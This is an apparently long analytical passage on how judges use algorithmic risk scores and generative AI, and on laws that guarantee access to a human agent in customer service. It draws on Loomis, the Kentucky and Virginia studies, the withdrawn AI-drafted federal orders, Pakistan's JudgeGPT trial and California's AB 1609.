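Researchers often measure a risk score's accuracy by comparing random pairs of defendants, one who was later rearrested and one who was not, and counting how often the rearrested defendant had the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found figures between 64% and 73%. The scores therefore predict rearrest better than guessing, but they rank roughly three pairs in ten the wrong way round.

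Turning a predicted probability into a recommendation requires someone to decide how much risk justifies detention. If 20% of defendants with a certain score would be rearrested before trial, detaining 100 of them prevents about 20 rearrests and locks up 80 people who would not have been rearrested. At a risk of 45%, the figures are 45 and 55. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates a tool's predictions from its recommendations because the same prediction can support many different recommendations.

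A judge may reject a recommendation because she thinks the forecast is wrong for this defendant, or because she accepts the forecast but would set a different risk threshold. Both kinds of rejection look the same in a court's records, though only the first is an attempt to correct the forecast.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

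The same report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were factors in deciding the right sentence. The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

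Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe would not disclose how it worked. The score described a group of similar offenders, although he was entitled to an individual sentence. It also took his gender into account. His expert witness added that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

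The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It held that he could check the answers about his criminal record and argue that the score was wrong. It also held that his sentence was still individual, because the judge had weighed other factors and was free to disagree with the score. The justices accepted that including gender made the forecasts more accurate, and found no proof that the judge himself had relied on gender. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

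The ruling limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may use a score to find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, to help assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether supervision would be safe. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

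That line is hard to apply. A judge who decides that an offender can't be supervised safely in the community will usually send him to prison, so a permitted use of the score can lead to the result that the ruling says the score must not determine. It is also hard to know when a score has changed a sentence. Loomis's judge said afterwards that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score, and the justices accepted this. The judge may well have been right, but he had sentenced Loomis only once, with the score in front of him, so he had no sentence decided without it for comparison. The Amsterdam court that examined Uber's account closures was more demanding and wanted evidence of what the company's reviewers had actually done.

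Green argues that human oversight can make a flawed tool acceptable without fixing it. The Loomis case fits his description quite well. The court allowed the use of COMPAS largely because a judge made the final decision, though Wisconsin had not yet finished checking the tool's accuracy on its own population. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, which she called a mistake.

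### Five warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court also required a written notice in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The notice must state the limits on the score's use and give five warnings: the method is secret; the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals; the tool compares defendants with a national sample, a comparison not validated for Wisconsin; some studies have raised doubts about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk; and the tool was made for corrections staff, not for sentencing. The court expected officials to update the warnings as new research appeared.

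*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that the notice will change little. The notice tells judges to be sceptical but not how sceptical, and it doesn't name the critical studies or describe how serious their findings were. A judge can't discount the score by the right amount without knowing how it works. She may also feel pressure to use a tool that other judges and policymakers endorse. Seeing the score may anchor her judgment, so that her own estimate stays close to it even if she knows it is weak evidence.

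This is an argument rather than a test result, and there is little direct evidence. Loomis's presentence report warned against using the score to decide whether to imprison someone, but both the prosecutor and the judge cited it. That is only one case. The European Commission's experiment with bankers and recruiters included a warning about discrimination, and participants still followed the biased system as often as the fair one. The experiment did not involve judges or criminal records.

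A warning that is identical in every file may lead a judge to discount all scores, but it can't help her tell a wrong score from a right one. A note about the particular defendant could help her do that. Wisconsin's corrections department explained, for example, that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. A judge who reads that beside such a defendant's score knows to check the rest of the file for violent offences.

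Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to state on the record how relevant the tool was to the case and what its strengths and weaknesses were. This would at least require them to address the warnings and give an appeal court something to examine, though a busy judge could still reuse the same paragraph in every case. A state could test whether the warnings affect sentencing by adding them to a random half of its reports and comparing the sentences.

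### How often judges depart from the score

How often judges depart from risk scores is easier to establish than whether their departures improve predictions or how those departures affect racial disparities. These questions need separate answers because frequent departures may make predictions worse, and departures that improve predictions may still widen the gap between racial groups.

Kentucky has used risk scores in bail decisions since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In June 2011 it began recommending that judges not require money from defendants with low or moderate scores. In a 2018 study, law professor Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the reform. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the beginning of 2016, more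 than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

Pretrial release rose even less. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the increase at 4 percentage points, and estimated that it would have been 37 points if judges had followed the recommendations. The 4-point increase is smaller than the 13 points partly because some defendants would have paid bail and gone home anyway. They save money when the judge stops requiring bail, but the number of people released stays the same.

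Albright used the same reform to test whether the recommendation itself changed judges' decisions. Judges already received the predictions before June 2011, so the reform added only the recommendation, which covered defendants below a cut-off. She compared how decisions changed for defendants who were covered and for high-risk defendants who were not. She also compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off, who had nearly the same scores but differed in whether they were covered. Because other things also changed at the cut-off, she subtracted the difference in decisions that had existed there before the reform.

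The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%, which implies that judges had been lenient in only about 20 to 30% of such cases before. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, which would mean they changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendants. If a judge releases a defendant against advice or without any, and the defendant commits a crime, the public will blame the judge, whereas some of the blame goes to the legislature if the judge followed the state's recommendation.

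The Intercept describes the reform as making the assessments mandatory, so part of the effect may have come from judges starting to read scores they had previously ignored. Those judges would have been responding to the prediction as well as to the advice.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In a 2024 article, Stevenson and her co-author found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But judges often departed from the recommendations, and the scores influenced them less over time. Use of the tool therefore faded in both states, and a study of only the first year in either one would have overestimated its lasting effect.

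In the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This figure doesn't measure the PSA's influence, because judges would have released many of these defendants without any advice. Only a comparison with the cases where judges saw no score can show how many. The 30% of cases in which judges departed from the recommendation looks high, since Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in only about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool could not take into account. But the override rate alone doesn't show whether the judges were right to depart.

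### Whether judges predict better when they depart

The Dane County trial is the strongest test of whether seeing a score improves a judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates between cases where the judge saw the score and cases where the judge did not, as did Imai and colleagues (2023) in an earlier analysis. As described in the first section, decisions based on the score alone were harsher than the judge's and tended to be worse.

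The trial may have been too small to detect an important effect. It covered 1,891 cases, about 945 in each half, and the main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of them. With those numbers, researchers have a good chance of detecting a change of about six percentage points, such as a fall from 30% to 24%, but would usually miss a change of three points. Three fewer missed hearings or rearrests per hundred defendants would matter a great deal to a county that handles thousands of cases a year.

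The trial's results are averages, and judges differ. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges individually to see whose overrides did better than the algorithm. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 20 of them miss court or are rearrested. The researchers estimated how many would have done so if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. An estimate of 16 would mean that the judge's overrides made things worse, while 24 would mean that she had useful information the algorithm lacked.

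Selective labels complicate the estimate, because some of those 80 low-scoring defendants were in jail and we can't observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the outcomes of their cases show roughly how such defendants behave as a group.

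About nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than random overrides would have. The rest did better than the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers collected information the algorithm did not use from case reports. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will offend or miss court. Only about six judges were in the successful group, so these differences are suggestive at best. They match the evidence from lending, where discretion helped when people had relevant information that the software lacked.

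Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found similar mistakes among judges in New York City. They trained a machine-learning model on past cases and compared its choices with the judges'. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to be too strict with low-risk people accused of serious ones. In a simulation, the model could have cut crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

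A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than they did. It applied their usual way of deciding to every case, without the influences that had swayed them on particular days. Much of the judges' error may therefore be inconsistency, which a review process could reduce without giving them new information.

These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the score. One reason may be that the New York researchers built a complex model on local data, whereas the PSA is a simple nine-factor score. Another possible reason is the difference between predictions and recommendations, since a score can rank defendants well and still produce bad recommendations if its designers set the cut-off too low. Moving the cut-off might correct the PSA's tendency to recommend unnecessary cash bail, even if its predictions stayed the same.

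Judges sometimes depart from a tool's recommendation for reasons other than the risk of reoffending. In Virginia, they gave young defendants shorter sentences than the tool suggested, although young people are more likely to reoffend. Judges have long been lenient with young people because they consider them less blameworthy. An auditor who looked only at reoffending would record these departures as errors. The simulation for Virginia shows the same conflict between aims. If judges had always followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The legislature had introduced the tool to get roughly that result, while the judges apparently had different aims.

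### Volunteers and sitting judges

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can choose past defendants whose behaviour they already know. Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict what defendants would do, and showed some of them an algorithm's estimate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these participants predicted more accurately than those without the estimate, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. This matches the general experiments on human and AI teams. In a similar experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

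Judges may respond differently from volunteers. A volunteer reads a short profile containing only relevant facts and earns more for an accurate forecast. A judge reads police reports and victims' statements and sees the defendant in person, so she has more chances both to notice something useful that the algorithm lacks and to be distracted. When sentencing, she also has to consider punishment and deterrence. If someone she released commits a murder, newspapers may name her. This gives her a reason, which volunteers don't have, to protect herself from blame by following a recommendation or to detain someone as a precaution.

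Feedback also affects how well people predict reoffending. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid (2018), members of the public predicted it about as well as COMPAS, but they learned after each answer whether it had been right. In later studies that gave no immediate feedback, people did considerably worse. Judges get feedback slowly, and only about the defendants they release, so long experience may teach them less about risk than one would expect.

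Judges also have settled habits. In a bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a two-factor rule best described how 75.5% of participants decided, although judges generally claim to weigh many factors. A judge with a two-factor rule may not use a nine-factor score, however good it is. Laboratory volunteers have no established rule of their own, so their results are probably more useful for showing which mistakes people can make with a score than for predicting how often a judge will follow it.

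### What discretion does to racial gaps

Defendants with the same risk score get the same recommendation, but judges don't have to treat them equally. In Kentucky, lenient recommendations helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores, so the gap between the two groups grew. Albright found that the main cause was differences between judges, since those who handled more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendations.

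If judges follow a tool's lenient recommendations less often in courts with more Black defendants, the racial gap across a state can widen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two judges each have 1,000 defendants whom the tool recommends for lenient bail. In the first court, 100 of them are Black and the judge follows the advice in 80% of cases. In the second, 500 are Black and the judge follows it in 40%. Across both courts, about 66% of white defendants get lenient bail, compared with about 47% of Black defendants. Training each judge to treat defendants in her own courtroom equally would not close that gap, because it comes from the difference between the courts.

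Albright suggests that recommendations give judges less political protection in racially mixed areas. Her data are consistent with that, but they don't show what the judges were thinking.

Judges in Virginia gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice would suggest, even though most other characteristics that predicted a departure from that advice, such as being young, were associated with leniency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the reason may be bias against another racial group. Green and Chen's volunteers also responded to the algorithm differently depending on the defendant's race. Seeing its estimates reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but affected the two groups unequally when the defendant was high-risk. In Dane County the result did not differ significantly by race or gender, but the trial was too small to detect a modest overall effect and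 even less able to detect one within a racial group.

Judges may also try to correct a disparity in the score itself. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Part of the disagreement is over what fairness means, and a tool mathematically cannot satisfy every definition when groups reoffend at different rates.

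Suppose that 60% of people labelled high risk reoffend, and 20% of those labelled low risk, whichever group they belong to. In a group of 100 where 40 people reoffend, the tool must label 50 as high risk. Twenty of those labels are wrong, which is a third of the 60 people who do not reoffend. In a group of 100 where 28 reoffend, it must label 20 as high risk, and eight of those labels are wrong, which is a ninth of the 72 who do not reoffend. Although each label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, people who do not reoffend are three times as likely to be labelled high risk if they belong to the first group. A judge who tried to equalise those error rates would have to treat people with the same score differently, which would widen the gap that Albright measured. Whether a departure makes bail fairer therefore depends partly on which of these gaps a court wants to reduce.

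### How modest the effects are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence doesn't suggest that judges rely on them too much. The main results, sorted by question, are these:

| Setting | Did judges depart from the advice? | Did they predict better when they departed? | What happened to racial gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
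| Kentucky bail, after 2011 | Often, and more so over time | These studies' figures don't show it | The gap widened for defendants with identical scores |
| Virginia sentencing | Often, and the scores mattered less over time | Unclear; following the tool would have meant less prison but slightly more reoffending | Departures went against Black defendants |
| Dane County bail trial | In about 30% of cases where they saw the score | The score alone tended to do worse than the judge | No significant difference by race |
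| The 62 bail judges | Often | For about one judge in ten | The better judges also beat the algorithm on fairness |

"Modest" reasonably describes the lasting effects. Seeing the score made no measurable difference in Dane County, and the early changes in Kentucky and Virginia faded. The word fits the short-term evidence less well, because Albright found that a recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by about half. The review does not cite her study or Stevenson's earlier work on Kentucky.

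A meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk tool. If courts would otherwise have locked up 40% of defendants, this would bring the share down to about 30%. The review also calls these reductions small, though a drop of this size would matter to most defendants. The quality of the evidence is a better reason for caution. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

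The Dane County trial offers the best support for the claim about over-reliance. The PSA was harsher than the judge, so if the judge had deferred to it too readily, unnecessary cash bail should have increased. The trial found no significant increase, but it tested only one tool in one county and could have missed a small effect. The high override rates elsewhere are weaker evidence, because over-reliance means following wrong advice, and a judge can do that often even if she also rejects a lot of good advice.

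Suppose a tool gives the wrong recommendation in 300 of 1,000 bail cases. A judge overrides it 300 times but chooses her overrides no better than at random, as most of the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did. She corrects 90 of the tool's errors, leaves the other 210 in place, and reverses 210 sound recommendations. The total number of errors rises from 300 to 420, so the defendants in her court would be better off if she deferred to the tool.

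## Rules that reserve judgment to a judge, and generative AI in courts

A judge who receives a risk score still has to write her own reasons for a bail decision or a sentence. A language model can write those reasons, summarize the evidence and write the order. Authorities in several countries let judges use such tools but reserve the decision to the judge. They are less clear about how much of the work behind a decision the judge has to do herself.

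### Where five countries draw the line

| Rule | What stays with the judge | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| France, data protection law, Article 47 | Any assessment of a person's behaviour, which may not rest on an automated evaluation of their personality | Research, summaries and drafts that don't evaluate anyone's personality |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 15 | Interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, issuing decisions | Help to organise court services, simplify judicial work and handle administrative tasks |
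| Virginia, criminal-justice law of 2025 | Decisions from bail to parole, some of which belong to other officials | Recommendations and predictions, which are open to legal challenge |
| Brazil, National Council of Justice Resolution 615/2025 | The decision and full responsibility for it | Research and drafting under the judge's supervision |
| China, Supreme People's Court opinion of 2022 | The decision, however far the technology advances | Finding similar cases, reviewing evidence, drafting, warning of unusual judgments |

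France is the strictest about automated tools that evaluate personality. Its rule appears in Forteza's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018), which a parliamentary committee adopted during a rewrite of the data protection law. No court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For other decisions with legal effects, the amendment bars only those based *solely* on such processing.

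A bank may avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a loan officer, but France's bar on automated personality evaluation applies in criminal court even when a judge makes the decision. A sentence based partly on a COMPAS score, like the one Eric Loomis challenged in Wisconsin, would probably be unlawful in France. The bar doesn't apply to a model that drafts the judgment in a contract dispute, because the model doesn't evaluate anyone's personality. The Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, has had a working group look for ways to use AI in its own work.

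Italy's rule, which Riva Crugnola (2026) calls a "riserva di umanità" (reserve of humanity), covers every kind of case. The Ministry of Justice must also authorise AI systems in the ordinary courts until the EU's AI Act is fully in force. The CSM, the council that governs Italy's judges and prosecutors, noted in its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025) that both groups could already access public AI tools, while the ministry's own were not yet available.

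The Italian law doesn't define when a judge has decided something. If a chatbot picks out the precedents, weighs two witnesses against each other and proposes a result, a judge who agrees with all of it has formally kept every decision the law reserves to her. Virginia's law has a similar gap. It requires the "involvement" of a human decision-maker but, unlike California's regulations, doesn't list what that person must know or examine.

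Brazil's resolution comes closest to dealing with this. It treats drafting help as low-risk if the judge supervises it and finalises the text, and if the draft follows her own instructions, above all on the merits of the case, which means she should have made up her mind before the software starts writing. The resolution also bans tools that don't allow human review, and tools that predict crime from someone's personality or behaviour to justify a court's decision.

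China's opinion lets judges decline AI help or stop using it at any time. It also encourages courts, as part of managing judges, to develop warnings for judgments that depart from those in similar cases. These warnings could catch careless or corrupt judgments, but they could also discourage a judge from treating an unusual case differently, even though she formally still makes the decision.

### Which court tools the AI Act counts as high-risk

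The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends judicial authorities to use it to help them research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Research software for judges can therefore be high-risk even if it never suggests who should win. The Act's preamble states that AI may support a judge's decision but must not replace it.

Purely administrative tools fall outside the category if they don't affect how a court decides individual cases. The preamble's examples include software that removes names from judgments and software that helps court staff communicate. The Act also exempts some tools that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, or prepare for an assessment. Tools that index or search a file, or translate its documents, would usually qualify. These exemptions don't cover tools that profile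 people.

A summary of witness statements is harder to classify. It is preparatory in the everyday sense, but choosing what to leave out is part of interpreting the facts. If the software omits a witness's admission that it was dark, the judge may never learn of this reason to doubt the testimony.

General chatbots may not count as high-risk, even when a clerk uses one for the research the Act describes, because their makers may not intend them for courts. An organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, but it isn't obvious that a clerk does this by typing a question. In any case, the oversight duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

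### From a prompt to a signed order

LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 61.6% of the US federal judges who answered a December 2025 survey used AI in their judicial work, though only 5.4% used it daily. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that 112 of the 502 judges approached for the survey replied, so judges interested in AI may be overrepresented. The judges also may not know which AI tools their staff use.

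When a clerk asks a chatbot to draft an order refusing to dismiss a lawsuit, the prompt already contains the outcome, and the draft will argue for it. If the judge chose that outcome, the chatbot is only putting her decision into legal language. If the clerk guessed it, or asked the chatbot who should win, the judge will first see the case as a finished argument for one side. The judge can't tell whether the clerk or the chatbot picked the outcome unless the clerk keeps the prompt or tells her.

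The judge or a second clerk can check the draft's citations by opening each case to confirm that it exists, contains the quoted words and ended as the draft claims. They can check the facts against the court file. Reasoning is much harder to check, because the worst fault may be a precedent or an argument that the draft leaves out. The judge would have to read both sides' papers herself to notice the omission.

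In July 2025, American federal judges withdrew two orders that contained errors in their citations and facts, the parts that are easiest to check. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the errors. One order, which paused a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools, misquoted the law, named parties who weren't in the case and referred to four people who appeared nowhere in it. The other, from New Jersey, concerned a lawsuit by investors in a drug company, CorMedix. It attributed invented quotations to earlier judgments and reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. In a letter to the judge, Senator Chuck Grassley pointed out that the order also included a made-up statement that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".

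The other side's lawyers caught the errors in both cases. Mississippi's lawyers did so within three days. CorMedix's lawyers wrote to the court 22 days after the ruling.

The Mississippi judge, Henry Wingate (2025), later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. In New Jersey, Julien Neals (2025) reported that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Both judges wrote that drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation checks, but that an early draft had mistakenly gone onto the public record before that review. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight". The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings. If so, their signatures gave the rulings legal force but did not show that anyone had checked them.

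These accounts come from the judges themselves, who gave them only after Grassley asked. Wingate had first called the errors "clerical" and replaced the order with a backdated version. Neither judge said how often the usual review catches mistakes, so it isn't clear from the letters whether it would have caught these.

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. That should expose an invented case or a false quotation, but it may not reveal a relevant case that the draft leaves out. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing after an intern broke both his unwritten ban and the law school's policy. Staff who break the written ban will have even more reason to hide it. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors would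 rather see courts embrace the technology. If staff used it openly, a judge could at least ask to see the prompt.

The federal courts' administrators take a middle position in their interim guidance of 31 July 2025, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described to the Senate. The guidance advises judges and staff not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It also recommends that they independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose that they used it.

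Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again declined to dismiss the investors' lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. He may have reached that result independently of the faulty research, or the first draft may have shaped how he saw the case. The same outcome would be expected either way, so it doesn't settle whether the draft influenced him.

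### What happens when a model plays the judge

Researchers can study the model's own judgment more cleanly by giving it a case that real judges have already decided. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's ruling either followed precedent or departed from it.

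Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* says the judges had been more easily swayed by legally irrelevant factors. On a strict view of the law, the model judged better. But a judge may reasonably think that the law allows some room for mercy, in which case sympathy should have affected the model's decisions. An accuracy test can't be used to settle this disagreement because it needs an agreed right answer. In their own summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran side with human judges and argue that AI should support them rather than replicate them.

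In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet the official qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears disputes over public contracts. The exam combines a multiple-choice test with a written judgment. They concluded that the models couldn't yet replace human adjudicators, even when they could search legal materials. Much stronger models have come out since, so the result is a poor guide to the models available to courts today.

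Models could also check judges instead of imitating them. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) discusses software that would flag a sentence when it departs from a judge's usual pattern in a way that suggests bias, so that the judge can reconsider before finalising it. The paper tested whether models have biases of their own, such as rating victims as more moral because they are victims. The models were modestly fairer than people but more prone to that bias. They also differed widely from one another and gave varying answers from run to run, so the software might flag a sentence on one run but not on another.

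Lawyers will try to persuade any model that advises a judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how far arguments can sway 20 model configurations acting as judges. It notes earlier findings that a model's size and use of step-by-step reasoning affect how persuadable it is. If so, a court that upgrades its model may also change how much a party gains from hiring a better lawyer.

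### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

The largest test with working judges is *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026). The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, got the chatbot and training in how to use it. Another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

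JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes for passages that match a judge's question. It passes the ten best matches to the model, which cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The judge can easily check that a source exists, but the ten passages may not include the precedent that matters most.

Judges with the specific training used the chatbot about four times as much as those with only the general course. They also asked it more often to improve or summarise text, and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder to verify.

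Court records were available only by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with more and fewer trained JudgeGPT users. A district with the median share of such judges resolved about 1,848 (6.3%) more cases a year than it would have with none. Appeals fell slightly. The researchers estimate that the courts saved at least $10 for every dollar they spent on JudgeGPT, because they would otherwise have needed more judges to do the same work.

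The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on speed. A fall in appeals could mean that the decisions were better, or that losing parties found polished reasons harder to attack. The researchers also had GPT compare judgments by the same judge from before and after the experiment, and the comparisons showed a slight improvement. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with GPT's choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But the judges had submitted these texts as part of their course, so the sample may not represent their daily work, and clearer writing doesn't show that the right side won.

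A judge made the decision in all three groups, so the trial measures what a chatbot and training add to a judge's work, but not the effect of reserving the decision to a judge. No field study appears to have measured that effect, which would require comparing judges' decisions with ones that software made alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that AI has had modest effects on judges, but their review doesn't answer this question because it covers risk scores and excludes drafting tools.

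### Faster judgments and the pull of a draft

Court delays harm people in a country like Pakistan, which had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. A family waiting years for a ruling on its land may prefer a judgment written with a chatbot's help to no judgment.

Suppose AI drafts let a court decide 1,063 cases a year instead of 1,000, the same 6.3% increase. If the drafts lead judges to the wrong result in 1% of cases they would otherwise have got right, about 11 people a year wrongly lose, while 63 more cases are decided. Most people would probably accept that for minor debts but not for prison sentences. At 6%, the drafts would produce about as many wrong results as extra judgments. Nobody knows the true error rate, and appeals would reveal only some of the errors, since the losing party has to notice the mistake and be able to afford an appeal.

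The risk probably depends on when the judge sees the draft, as the experiment by Agudo and colleagues suggests. A judge who reads the file, decides on a result and then asks for a draft faces less risk than one who starts from the draft. That favours Brazil's approach over rules that only require the judge to make the final decision.

Time pressure could undo this. De Robbio (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice*, warns that AI combined with pressure on Italian judges for output is dangerous. A judge who saves an hour on drafting can use it to read the file. If her court gives her more cases instead, she loses that hour and may only be able to keep up by starting from the AI's draft.

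## The right to reach a person in customer service

A judge who starts from a chatbot's draft can still discard it, but the person who answers a company's customer-service line often has much less power. She may work for an outside call centre, see the same account screen as the chatbot, and have to refer any large refund request to a department that customers can't phone.

Suppose an online shop charges a customer twice for a €90 coat, and its chatbot tells him that both payments are valid. If he reaches an agent, she may spot the mistake and refund him, but she may also repeat what the chatbot said, or agree with him and open a ticket that nobody answers. By contrast, EU law gives refused credit applicants the right to have the decision itself reviewed if they ask.

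The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, has separate rules for communicating with users and for deciding their complaints. According to Freshfields' *Digital fitness check and Digital Fairness Act part 8*, online intermediaries may not rely solely on automated tools to communicate directly with their users. Platforms must also have staff supervise their decisions on users' complaints. With only the first rule, an employee could answer a user's messages while software rejected his complaint without staff supervision.

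### A passenger who had already reached a person

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

Moffatt complained and sent a screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt still didn't get the refund. He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

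A legal right to speak to an agent within 15 minutes would not have got Moffatt his money. He had reached an employee who understood the mistake, but he found no one willing and able to correct it.

### What AB 1609 requires

Some American states, including Maine and Utah, have focused on making companies disclose that a chatbot isn't human, according to the National Law Review. California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, contains a similar rule but also regulates how customers get from the chatbot to a person.

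The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), counts a business's nationwide revenue towards the $500 million threshold and protects customers whose account address is in California. The law covers businesses whether or not they use chatbots, so its limits on waiting also protect people who call an ordinary phone line. It doesn't cover services that have a free option, such as an app that charges only for extra features.

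During business hours, a company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform it uses for customer service. The company complies if a commonly understood command works, so a phone system that responds to the word "agent" may be enough even if it never mentions the option. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the June version of the bill would also have required the feature to be clear and conspicuous. The final law omits those words.

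The company can apparently choose between a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes and an appointment within one business day. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the customer made this choice in the April version and could also choose between text, email and phone.

After the first agent answers, the company must also try to keep each later wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour, including time in "escalation queues". This helps customers whose first agent can't solve the problem. But the law defines an agent only as a natural person who provides customer service or technical help for the company, and the definition sets no requirement for what the agent must be able to change. Almost any live representative would therefore satisfy the 15-minute rule, which answers CalChamber's question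 about it.

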